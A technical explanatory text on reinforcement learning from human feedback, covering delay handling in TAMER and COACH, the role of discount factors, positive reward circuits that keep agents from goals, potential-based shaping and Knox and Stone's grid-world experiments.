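The two methods differ when the trainer presses twice for the same move. If both presses are credited entirely to that move, its aggregate label is 2. With individual labels, the program gets two examples labeled 1, so its prediction approaches 1 sooner but does not exceed it. A trainer with only two keys can therefore vary the strength of feedback when labels are aggregated. Knox and Stone told their participants that the rate of feedback determined its strength, which is true of aggregate labels.

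Aggregate labels mix the strength of the trainer's approval with certainty about which action she meant. A label of 0.4 may mean that she approved only mildly, or that she approved fully but may have meant another action. Individual labels avoid this problem by keeping the strength in the label and the certainty in a separate weight.

The designer must also decide how to treat steps that received no signal. In the grid world, the program trained on every step, so a step that received no credit became an example with the label 0, and silence counted as a neutral judgement. When Knox and Stone reused the Mountain Car recordings for a later analysis, they updated the model only where the trainer had given a signal.

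### A fixed lag and a decaying trace

Real-time COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues ran on their robot, uses the trainer's signal to change the policy directly and deals with delay without a density. It assumes a fixed lag of d steps, so a signal that arrives now refers first of all to the action d steps ago. An eligibility trace then spreads the signal to older actions. The trace is a running record in which the weight of every past action shrinks by a factor λ, a number from 0 to 1, at each step:

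trace ← λ × trace + contribution of the action d steps ago

policy parameters ← policy parameters + learning rate × signal × trace

An action's contribution is the change in the policy parameters that would make the action more likely. An action k steps before the lagged one has a weight of λᵏ.

The robot, a TurtleBot with a camera, chose an action every 33 milliseconds. MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 steps, a lag of 0.198 seconds, the lower end of their range of human delays. The trainer could give +1, −1 or +4 on a game controller. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's weight halved about every 13.5 steps, or 0.45 seconds. About 62% of the trace's total weight lies on actions between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the press, and 38% on older ones. This resembles a delay density that starts at 0.2 seconds and has a long tail.

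For +4, λ was 0.9999, which means a weight takes almost four minutes to halve. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, so a +4 at the end of a session would still give the session's first action about 70% of the maximum weight. The slow decay was meant to reinforce a long sequence of actions rather than to allow for reaction time, which is far shorter. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and finally gave a +4 to reinforce the whole approach.

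MacGlashan and colleagues also trained the robot with TAMER, using a delay distributed uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. At 33 milliseconds per step, this divides each signal among about 18 actions. TAMER did not learn to approach the cylinder in this way, which the researchers expected because it cannot reinforce a long history of behaviour. The comparison was informal, with one of the researchers as the trainer, and the two algorithms differ in much more than their treatment of delay.

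Once a trace has had time to build up, its weights sum to 1/(1−λ), whereas TAMER's shares sum to 1. The trace's sum is 20 for λ = 0.95 and 10,000 for λ = 0.9999. A larger λ spreads a signal further back and, unless the designer reduces the learning rate, also increases its total effect.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH to policies that a neural network computes from raw images. They tested this version, Deep COACH, in Minecraft, where people trained agents in 10 to 15 minutes. Each step lasted just over a second, and they found that a lag of one step worked for their task and trainers. Because d must be a whole number, the only shorter lag was zero. A fixed lag therefore cannot represent a delay of half a second with steps this long, while a density can divide the signal between two steps.

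Deep COACH also limits how far back a signal can reach. Each press closes a window of the most recent steps, which has a maximum length and never extends past the previous press. The program stores these windows, repeatedly draws some at random, calculates a trace for each and averages the traces into one update, so a single press can contribute to many updates. Because the policy may have changed since the press, the program multiplies each action's contribution by its current probability divided by its probability at the time. An action that had a probability of 0.5 then and 0.8 now counts 1.6 times.

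Arumugam and colleagues compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER, a 2017 system by Warnell and colleagues that extends TAMER with a neural network. Deep TAMER had learned to play an arcade game satisfactorily, but they object that Warnell and colleagues did not report how many signals the trainers needed to give.

### Delay, λ and γ

A delay density, λ and γ all assign weights according to time, and for that reason people easily confuse them.

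| Quantity | What it weights | Direction | What should determine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay density, or lag d | Past moves, by how likely the trainer was to mean them | Back from the signal | The trainer's response time |
| λ | Past moves, by how much of the signal they should also receive | Back from the move the signal refers to | How long a stretch of behaviour a signal should reinforce |
| γ | Future rewards, by how much they count now | Forward from the move | What the trainer's numbers mean and how far ahead the agent should plan |

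Standard value-learning algorithms with eligibility traces add to the confusion because they multiply the trace by γλ at each step, whereas COACH multiplies it by λ alone.

Raising γ does not fix the problem of signals that arrive one step late, even though it makes the agent take account of the reward on the step after each move. To see why, suppose the trainer in the corridor gives +1 for every move to the right and 0 for every move to the left. If the program credits these signals correctly, a myopic agent learns to go right in both cells.

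Now suppose every signal arrives one step late and the program credits it to the current move. The only way into B is to go right from A, so the agent receives +1 in B whatever it does there. In A it always receives 0, because it has either just started or just gone left. The +1 for entering G arrives after the episode has ended, so the agent never receives it.

With γ = 0, both actions in each cell now have the same value, so the agent has no preference. With γ = 0.9, going right from B is worth 1, while going back and forth between B and A is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26, so the agent never enters G. Lowering γ doesn't help, because at any value above 0, returning to B still adds more than entering G, which adds nothing. With the correct lag, the same signals lead the agent to G for every γ below about 0.62.

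Raising γ brings the delayed judgement of the current move into that move's value, but also brings in the judgements of all later moves. The agent then learns to collect as much approval as possible instead of choosing the move that the trainer rates highest. A designer who wants only the highest-rated move has to correct for the lag and leave γ unchanged.

Using λ to account for the delay causes a different problem. If the robot's program had used λ = 0.95 without a lag, the six latest actions would have received about 26% of the trace's weight, although the trainer could not yet have reacted to them. These actions would also have had the highest individual weights.

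Like γ, λ applies per step. A λ of 0.95 halves an action's weight in 0.45 seconds when steps last 33 milliseconds, but in 1.35 seconds when they last 100. To keep the halving time at 0.45 seconds with the longer steps, the designer must lower λ to about 0.86. A delay density defined in seconds needs no adjustment, because the program recalculates each action's share of the credit from the actual times of the steps.

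### How much does the length of the window matter?

*Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026) still uses a time window to credit feedback to earlier states, and cites the 2009 version of TAMER for the method. The agent learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, some good and some flawed. A person watches a replay of the flawed ones and presses keys to approve or disapprove, and training then shifts the policy towards approved actions and away from disapproved ones. Several presses in quick succession shift the policy more, much as they do with aggregate labels.

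Their standard window is 600 milliseconds, and they compared it with a shorter and a longer one. In the test, a simulated agent trained on 10 good and 50 flawed demonstrations had to follow the right and bottom edges of an area to reach a goal.

| Window | Episodes that reached the goal | Steps in a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 68.8% | 12.4% |
| 600 ms | 70.8% | 9.7% |
| 1000 ms | 75.8% | 11.9% |

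The longest window had the highest success rate, and the middle one was best at keeping the agent out of hazards. Each result is an average over five training runs with different random seeds, and it is unclear whether the differences would hold up with more runs. Poole and Lee give standard deviations of 0.43 to 0.46 for the success rates, which match the spread of single episodes that either succeed or fail. At a success rate of 0.708, for example, that spread is √(0.708 × 0.292), or about 0.45. It would be just as large if all five runs had the same success rate, so these standard deviations do not measure how much the runs differed.

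The test also used recordings, so the agent's behaviour was already fixed when the person judged it. In live training, the agent may change its behaviour after every signal, so crediting the wrong move can affect what the trainer sees and judges next. The length of the window may therefore matter more in live training than it did in this test.

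## Why can praise keep an agent from its goal?

An agent can credit every signal to the right move and still not finish its task. If a trainer praises often and the agent adds up the praise, it may collect more reward by wandering than by reaching the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the praise.

### Trainers praise more than they punish

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot moved around a kitchen and experimented with flour, eggs, a bowl, a spoon and a tray, while the participant used a mouse to send feedback between −1 and +1. On average, 69.8% of a participant's signals were positive.

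Most participants (16 of the 18, according to Knox and Stone) already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. This counts against the researchers' first explanation, that the robot was earning more praise as it improved. Thomaz and colleagues offer two others. People may have felt that the robot needed encouragement, and some said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from praise. They may also have given up on punishment because the robot did not visibly react to it.

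Some of the praise was apparently meant to tell the robot which object to use next. Participants could attach a signal to an object, and 15 of the 18 sent signals about the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. The algorithm ignored the object and treated the signal as an ordinary reward.

Knox and Stone found an even more consistent bias when they went back to two experiments with TAMER, in which 27 people had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 had taught one to solve Mountain Car. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines in a game, yet their trainers gave more praise than punishment.

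Not all trainers are biased toward praise. The dog trainers in a study by Ho and colleagues punished about as much as they rewarded. Most of them still created a positive circuit, because whether a circuit is positive depends only on the signals for the steps in it.

### When a loop is worth more than the goal

The value of a positive circuit, a loop with a total reward above zero, depends heavily on γ. Knox and Stone give the example of a loop with an average reward of 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that follows it forever has a return of about

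0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

The same loop is worth 5 at γ = 0.9, about 1.7 at γ = 0.7 and 0.5 at γ = 0. At γ = 1 its value is infinite, so no finite reward at the goal can make up for leaving the loop.

We can calculate how large the reward at the goal has to be. Suppose the agent can collect r per step indefinitely. It can instead take n steps towards the goal, also earning r for each, and then make a final move that earns R and ends the episode.

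return from staying = r / (1 − γ)

return from finishing = r(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) + γⁿR

Finishing is better by γⁿ × (R − r/(1 − γ)). For any γ above 0, the agent should head for the goal, however near it is, only if R is greater than r/(1 − γ). With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the reward for the final move must exceed 50. A trainer whose approval key is worth +1 would have to press it more than fifty times for that one move, which lasts 0.8 seconds in Knox and Stone's grid world.

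The corridor has such a loop if the trainer gives correctness labels of 1 for every move to the right and 0 for every move to the left. An agent that starts in A and goes right twice earns 1 + γ. If it instead goes right to B, left to A, right to B and so on, it earns 1 on every other step:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²)

Going back and forth is better when 1/(1 − γ²) > 1 + γ, which simplifies to γ² + γ > 1 and holds once γ exceeds about 0.618. The agent then never enters G, even though all the labels are correct and it does what its learning objective requires.

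| γ | Entering G | Back and forth, labels 1 and 0 | Back and forth, labels 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.96 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.26 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 50.25 | 0.50 |

These are returns from A. The tie at γ = 0 does no harm, because the myopic agent goes right from A and then decides again in B, where it prefers the label 1 to the label 0.

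If the trainer marks wrong moves with −1, the rewards for the two moves of the loop sum to zero. The loop's return is 1 − γ + γ² − …, or 1/(1 + γ), which is below 1 + γ for every γ above 0. The corridor then has no loop with a positive total reward, and the agent enters G.

This solution depends on the trainer scolding as reliably as she praises. Suppose she praises every correct move but overlooks a third of the wrong ones, so that the average label for going left is −0.67. At γ = 0.9, the loop is then worth (1 − 0.9 × 0.67)/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.1, which is more than the 1.9 for entering G. At γ = 0.99, overlooking one wrong move in twenty is enough to make the loop worth more than entering G. A trainer may also praise moves that lead away from the goal, as some of the dog trainers did when they rewarded every step onto the path.

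### What a constant adds to the return

General friendliness can have this effect even when the trainer's signals rank the moves perfectly. Suppose she adds a constant c to every signal. In a continuing task, the return from every state rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

The increase is the same for every state and every policy, so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task with T steps left, the sum stops at the end of the episode:

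c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

This amount depends on T, which the agent can influence. A positive c therefore rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and a negative c rewards it for finishing sooner. At γ = 0 the expression equals c for any T, so a myopic agent is unaffected. At γ = 1 it equals cT, so every extra step adds the full constant. The constant also has no effect when all episodes have the same length regardless of what the agent does. This condition matters for rewards learned from comparisons, because they can contain an unknown constant.

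If a trainer adds 1.2 to every reward in the original corridor and γ is 0.9, the final move from B earns 11.2 and every other move earns 1.2. An agent that never enters G earns a return of 1.2/(1 − 0.9) = 12, so it stays in the corridor, even though the trainer rewards entering G far more than any other move. With γ = 0.99, adding only 0.11 has the same effect, because the final move then earns 10.11 and staying earns 0.11/(1 − 0.99) = 11.

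A designer could reverse the effect by making all human reward negative, so that the agent maximizes its return by ending every episode as soon as possible. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every terminal state is a goal. In a driving task, for example, an agent could end its penalties by crashing. The trainer could also no longer decide which endings are good. The designer could instead attach a positive value to the end of the episode, or treat the task as continuing so that the agent can still receive praise after reaching the goal.

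### Extra rewards that do not create loops

Programmers ran into positive circuits before anyone connected them with human reward. To help an agent learn, programmers often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes their account of the problem. The agent earned reward whenever it headed for the goal and received no penalty for riding away, so it kept circling the starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

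The slides explain a paper with the same title. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards each move from s to s′ by

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, and it works because the intermediate potentials cancel along any route. The first move contributes −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁), the next contributes −γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. If the terminal state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The total is the same for a route that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

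Suppose the potentials in the corridor are the optimal values, Φ(A) = 9, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(G) = 0. With γ = 0.9, the extra rewards are 0 for going right from A, −0.9 for going left from A, −10 for going right from B and −1.9 for going left from B. An agent that starts in A and goes right twice gets 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9 in extra return. An agent that stays in A forever gets −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9, and one that goes back and forth gets 0.9 × (−1.9)/(1 − 0.81) = −9. Shaping lowers every policy's return from A by 9, so it cannot make the loop more attractive than the goal.

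Adding these extra rewards to the programmed ones gives 0, −0.9, 0 and −1.9, which are the optimal advantages of the four moves. If a trainer's signals were optimal advantages, none of them would be above zero, so she would never create a positive circuit.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape and notes that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. (If potentials are negative, a loop can collect positive shaping rewards, but the agent then gets just as much by finishing.) Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, draw a parallel with conservative vector fields in physics. Gravity is one such field, and a hiker who returns to her starting point has gained no height, whichever way she walked. Wiewiora also proves that, given the same experience, a Q-learning agent with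 shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial action values are higher by the potential Φ(s).

According to Ng and colleagues, extra reward that is not based on potentials may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In one of Klassen's examples, each ordinary move earns −1, the last move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If moving towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, that move earns +2 in total, while moving back still earns −1. Each round trip then earns 1, so an agent that repeats it forever collects more than 100. With potentials that rise by 3 per state towards the goal, moving back also loses the 3, so a round trip earns −2, as it did before the bonus.

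A trainer who praises progress and stays silent about retreat gives the same kind of bonus as Randløv and Alstrøm did. To match potential-based shaping, she would have to take back the praise, adjusted for discounting, whenever the agent undid its progress. Even that would not teach a task by itself, because such shaping preserves the best policy of a reward that already exists. If her shaping signals are the agent's only reward, every policy has the same return from a given starting state.

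### What happens as γ rises

Whether real trainers create harmful loops is an empirical question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) reports two experiments on episodic tasks. Knox and Stone's longer article on framing, which earlier sections draw on, analyses the same data further, so it is not a replication.

One experiment reused recordings from the 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents. A program learned a fixed model to predict each trainer's reward. A separate agent then used these predictions as its reward and practised for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 values of γ between 0 and 1. An episode ended when the car reached the top of the hill or after 400 steps.

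At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 episodes with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the 19. The agents had still learned from the reward, since with every model the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. At γ = 1, the agents did well for a while, then quickly got worse at the task as they learned how to collect more reward. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each repeated roughly the same loop until time ran out.

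Because each model stayed the same while γ changed, the trainers' feedback cannot explain the differences. The fixed models are also the experiment's main weakness. The trainers had taught a TAMER agent, which acts myopically, and they never saw a car going round in circles. If they had, they might have stopped praising it. Knox and Stone also caution that for values of γ between 0 and 1, a different learning algorithm might have found policies with more reward.

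In the other experiment, trainers could react. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, taught a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key to give a reward of +1 and another to give −1. The agent ran VI-TAMER, which predicts the trainer's reward as TAMER does, then plans with those predictions using value iteration. It swept through all the states about 40 times per move, so its behaviour was always close to optimal for the current predictions and the chosen γ. Its failures therefore suggest a problem with the learning objective rather than poor optimisation.

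Each participant trained an agent with one of five discount factors. After exclusions, 42 remained: 10 at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1. Training stopped when the agent had reached the goal five times or after 300 steps. Knox and Stone report that the success rate fell steadily as γ rose, and they compared the number of agents that reached the goal all five times:

| Comparison | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
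|---|---|
| γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 | 0.4444 |
| γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 | 0.0325 |
| γ = 0 and γ = 1 | 0.0006 |

With these group sizes, the p-values correspond to full success for all 10 agents at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 is weaker, since a standard correction for three tests would require a p-value below about 0.017. The results give no reason to prefer γ = 0 to γ = 0.7. Knox and Stone had predicted in 2012 that γ = 0 would do best, but the later article predicts only that low values will.

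In each of the five groups, every agent that never reached the goal had a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than every agent that did. We would expect this if positive circuits kept agents from the goal, but not if trainers were just praising good performance. The ratio that separated the two kinds of agent fell as γ rose, so it took proportionally less praise to keep a more far-sighted agent from the goal.

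Knox and Stone also searched the final reward models for positive circuits, which they could do exactly because the grid has a finite number of cells. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, including half of those from trainers who had given mostly negative reward. Of the seven models without a positive circuit, one came from the group with γ = 0.7 and two each came from the groups with 0.9, 0.99 and 1. All ten models in the γ = 0 group therefore contained a positive circuit, but all ten agents reached the goal every time, because the circuits had no effect on agents that did not look ahead.

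The final models cannot explain every failure. At γ = 1, two of the seven final models had no positive circuit, yet only one agent reached the goal five times. A trainer may have removed a loop late in the session, after the agent had already spent many of its 300 steps in it.

Trainers adapted somewhat. All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave mostly positive reward, compared with five of eight at γ = 0.7, and most trainers at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." The preference for praise is thus partly a response to how the agent behaves, and the bias in the older studies may be partly due to their low discount factors. Even with this adaptation, most agents at γ = 1 did not reach the goal, at least within 300 steps, or four minutes.

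The groups were small, and the experiment used a single maze. Participants who gave very little feedback were excluded, and six of the eight people missing from the analysis were in the groups with γ = 0.99 and γ = 1. Knox and Stone warn that different instructions, reward methods, key values or algorithms might produce qualitatively different results. For instance, making a key worth −3 instead of −1 would turn many positive circuits negative.

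### Why earlier systems discounted so heavily

When a programmer writes the reward, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone noticed that systems trained by people mostly used lower values. In episodic tasks, Thomaz and Breazeal used 0.75, and Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues, who trained a robot by voice, used 0.9. In continuing tasks, Isbell and colleagues used 0.7 for a software agent in an online community, Suay and Chernova used 0.75, and León and colleagues used 0.9. TAMER uses 0. The one apparent exception is Pilarski's system, which used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so it still discounted reward steeply in real time.

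Positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn net positive reward, help to explain why low discount factors worked in episodic tasks. A loop that averages 0.5 per step has a return of 2 at γ = 0.75 and 5 at γ = 0.9, so a trainer can make the goal more rewarding than the loop with a few extra key presses. At γ = 0.99 the loop's return is 50, and she would need about fifty. In the cake-baking experiment, where γ was 0.75, 17 of the 18 participants taught the robot the task although most of their feedback was positive.

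This does not show that designers chose low discount factors for that reason. Knox and Stone had to write to researchers to learn three of the values, and they report that nobody had pointed out the pattern before. Positive circuits also explain little about the continuing tasks on the list, because a general surplus of praise adds the same amount to the value of every state there. In both kinds of task, designers may have chosen low values partly because they make the agent's job simpler. The smaller γ is, the less the agent has to work out about the future, and at γ = 0 it only has to predict the trainer's next signal.

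The case for myopia is also weaker in episodic tasks without a goal to reach. In 2012, Knox and Stone suspected that γ = 0 would generally be best in common episodic tasks, because TAMER had also succeeded in Tetris, a simplified form of robot soccer and balancing a pole on a moving cart. In pole balancing, however, the episode ends when the pole falls, so a surplus of praise would push a far-sighted agent to keep the pole up for longer, as the trainer wants.

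## When can an agent plan ahead on human reward?

Setting γ to 0 makes positive circuits harmless, but it leaves all the planning to the trainer. In the corridor, a myopic agent learns nothing about A from praise for entering G. Unless its reward model generalises from one cell to the other, the trainer has to judge moves in both. In the grid world from the previous section, where the shortest route takes 19 moves, she may have to judge most of them. Knox and Stone say that myopic learning forces the trainer to "micromanage" the agent.

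The myopic agent also learns less, because its reward model can contain a policy but not the goal behind it. If someone blocks the route it learned, knowing which moves were good along that route helps little. With a higher γ, the trainer can reward only arrival at the goal, or penalise every step until then, and the agent can work out the moves. It may find a way round an obstacle, or even a better route than the one the trainer had in mind.

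Myopia does make the programmer's job easier. Predicting the trainer's next signal is ordinary supervised learning, which offers well-developed methods for choosing between models.

### How VI-TAMER works

VI-TAMER combines TAMER's reward model with value iteration, the "VI" in its name. Its three parts run at the same time:

1. The agent chooses a move by looking one step ahead. For each action, it adds the predicted human reward to γ times the value of the next state, and takes the action with the highest total.
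2. The program updates the reward model from the trainer's key presses, using a delay density and aggregate labels as TAMER does.
3. Every 20 milliseconds, the program sweeps through all the states and recalculates their values from the latest reward model.

With R̂(s, a) as the predicted human reward, each sweep applies this update to every state:

V(s) ← maxₐ [ R̂(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

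This is the Bellman optimality equation with a learned reward in place of a programmed one. At γ = 0 the second term is zero, and VI-TAMER behaves exactly like TAMER.

Suppose the corridor is a continuing task, so that entering G returns the agent to A, and the trainer has given a single +1, for going right from B. If the model has learned this label and predicts 0 for everything else, the values at γ = 0.9 are about 5.26 in B and 4.74 in A. Looking one step ahead from A, the agent values going right at 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74 and going left at 0.9 × 4.74 ≈ 4.26, so it goes right even though the trainer has never judged a move in A. A myopic agent with the same model would have no preference in A.

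With 30 cells and four actions, the 40 or so sweeps between moves amount to about 4,800 calculations. A change in the reward near the goal can affect the start cell's value within one move, because each sweep carries the effect back at least one cell. The exact values may take longer to settle, since at γ = 0.99 value iteration guarantees only that 40 sweeps reduce the largest error to at most 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of its former size. The agent can rank actions correctly well before the values are accurate, and Knox and Stone estimate that its behaviour lags behind changes in the reward model by a few moves at most.

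MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the program needs a model of the environment to plan this way, and that the designer has to treat the end of the task specially. TAMER's decision rule has neither requirement.

### Why returning to the start helps

In the episodic corridor, correctness labels of 1 and 0 kept a far-sighted agent from entering G. If G leads back to A, an agent that always goes right earns a label of 1 on every step:

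1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

No label is larger than 1, so no behaviour can earn a higher return than the agent's for any γ below 1. At γ = 0.9 the agent's return is 10, compared with 5.26 for going back and forth between A and B. At γ = 0.99 the returns are 100 and about 50. The loop is still a positive circuit, but the agent no longer has to give up future praise to reach the goal.

Treating the task as continuing has the same effect as adding a bonus for entering G, equal to γ times the value of the start. At γ = 0.9, this bonus is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so entering G is worth 1 + 9 = 10, and going left from B is worth 0 + 9 = 9. This bonus grows with the trainer's praise, whereas a designer who set a fixed bonus would have to guess how much praise the agent would miss.

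Some patterns of praise are still unsafe. When γ is close to 1, the best loop is roughly the one with the highest average reward per step. Suppose a trainer on a 19-move route praises only one move in the middle and ignores the step back. Walking the whole route then yields a reward of 1 every 19 moves, while stepping back and forth yields 1 every two moves, so a far-sighted agent steps back and forth. Praising only the arrival avoids this problem, because the agent has to walk the whole route again before it can repeat that move.

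### The continuing-task experiment

Knox and Stone first tested this idea with trainers in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). They repeated the grid-world study with new participants from Mechanical Turk, but made the goal lead back to the start. They recruited 25 people for each of five discount factors. After exclusions, 20 remained at γ = 0, 21 at 0.7, 20 at 0.9, and 23 each at 0.99 and 1. Their later article on framing reports the same experiment.

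Success no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal five times within 300 steps, the highest share of any group. At γ = 1, where returns in a continuing task can be infinite, 12 of 23 did so. Even this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.0574), and no other pair of groups differed significantly. With about 20 agents per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points, so the results below γ = 1 are better described as similar than as equal.

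Better trainers probably don't explain the improvement at high γ. A myopic agent behaves the same whether the task is episodic or continuing, so the two γ = 0 groups should have done equally well. The new group did somewhat worse, though not significantly, and Knox and Stone suggest this was due to chance or a weaker group of participants.

In the episodic experiment, the agents that never reached the goal had received proportionally more praise than the others. But in the continuing version, agents that received proportionally more praise tended to be more successful at γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9, as one would expect if trainers praise good performance. At γ = 0.99 and 1, there was no significant relation between praise and success.

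### Did the agents learn the goal?

If all values of γ below 1 lead to similar success, the designer needs another reason to prefer a high value. Knox and Stone therefore tested what the successful agents had learned besides the route, using data from up to 10 episodes or 450 steps of training.

In one test, each agent started from ten different cells that were not on the shortest route and had 100 steps to reach the goal from each. Agents trained with higher discount factors succeeded more often, and 18 of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten cells. Copying what it had learned in neighbouring cells on the route would have helped an agent in only some of these cells.

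However, Knox and Stone point out a confound. Agents with different discount factors may have visited these cells more or less often during training, so some of the far-sighted agents may have done well because their trainers had already corrected them there, not because they could plan from the goal.

The other test placed an obstacle two cells below the goal, on the shortest route. The researchers set the predicted reward to 0 for the two moves that had led into the blocked cell, since the trainer had never judged those moves with the obstacle in place. Each agent again had 100 steps to reach the goal.

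| γ | Trainers | Agents that reached the goal five times | Of these, agents that got round the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 1 |

Nine of the 19 agents trained with γ = 0.99 got round the obstacle, compared with 1 of the 14 trained with γ = 0.9 and none trained with a lower γ. The advantage of 0.99 over 0.9 is probably real (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02), but the evidence comes from a single obstacle in a single maze.

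Ten of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99 still failed. A high γ allows an agent to learn the goal from the reward, but only if the trainer's rewards express the goal. Many participants described a strategy close to +1 for every correct move and −1 for every other move, which conveys only a policy. The 1 and 0 labels in the corridor also convey only a policy, because entering G earns no more than going from A to B. An agent trained with those labels has no special reason to look for another way to G if the usual one is closed.

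### When the agent cannot update every state

VI-TAMER can sweep through all states because there are only 30. In larger problems, programs usually focus on the states the agent can reach soon. To see how this affects learning from people, Knox and Stone built aVI-TAMER, which updates values along imagined paths of 40 steps from the agent's current position. It chooses these paths with Upper Confidence Trees (UCT), a search method that first succeeded in games such as Go.

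In the continuing grid world at γ = 0.99, 22 trainers taught agents that planned with VI-TAMER and 19 taught agents that planned with aVI-TAMER. The VI-TAMER agents first reached the goal after an average of 93 steps (median 70), while the aVI-TAMER agents took an average of 272 (median 250). The aVI-TAMER agents were much less likely to reach the goal ten times within 450 steps (p = 0.0001).

Knox and Stone suspect that praise is again part of the problem. All values start at 0, and a surplus of praise raises the value of any state the agent updates. The agent therefore values familiar states above those it has not yet considered, so it keeps returning to them and updating them.

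An extreme case in the continuing corridor shows how this can happen. Suppose the program updates only A, where the agent is, and the trainer's labels average 1 for going right and 0.2 for going left, which keeps the agent in A. At γ = 0.99, the value of A climbs towards 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, while B keeps its initial value of 0. Going right then appears worth 1 and staying in A appears worth 20. With full sweeps, the value of always going right would be 100.

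In the real experiment, the trainer also cannot judge moves near the goal until the agent gets there. The agent therefore has to reach the goal before it can learn the rewards that would lead it there. Maps of the learned values support this account, because many cells far from the agent's path still had their initial value of 0.

The local planner also made fewer updates per move, a median of 589 compared with VI-TAMER's 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this matters much, because with four possible actions in each cell, even four times as many updates would extend the exhaustive part of the search by less than one move.

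Starting all values high would encourage the agent to visit new states, but the agent would then spend a long time on behaviour the trainer has already discouraged, and she might conclude that it cannot learn. The reward model also keeps changing. Resetting the values after every change would discard what the agent has worked out, but if they are set high only once, the encouragement wears off before later changes. In 2013, Knox and Stone ruled out high initial values for complex tasks for these reasons. Their later article is more open to a mild version, in which the reward model starts at an estimate of the average human reward, but they did not test it.

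With the local planner, making the task continuing no longer gave a clear advantage. Another 18 people trained aVI-TAMER in the episodic version, and their agents did about as well overall. The continuing version may have made good behaviour more stable. Of the agents that completed an early episode by the shortest route, 4 of 11 later relapsed in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one (p = 0.0923).

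The Mountain Car recordings gave a more favourable result. Knox and Stone reran their earlier analysis of 19 fixed reward models, again with a learning algorithm that favours nearby states, but made the task continuing by sending the car back to the start whenever it reached the top. The continuing version did better at every tested γ from 0.3 upwards, and at γ = 0.99 the car needed about 153 fewer steps per episode on average. Average performance was best at γ = 0.7, though the difference from γ = 0 was not statistically significant, and was especially poor above 0.9. The earlier caveat, that these trainers had taught myopic agents, still applies.

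### When a worse planner does better

Knox and Stone next added a pit closer to the start than the goal, so that trainers could no longer succeed by punishment alone. In the episodic version, both the pit and the goal ended the episode, so an agent that received only punishment would head for the pit. In the continuing version, both sent the agent back to the start. Each of the two planners was tested on both versions at γ = 0.99, making four groups, with 14 to 16 trainers remaining in each.

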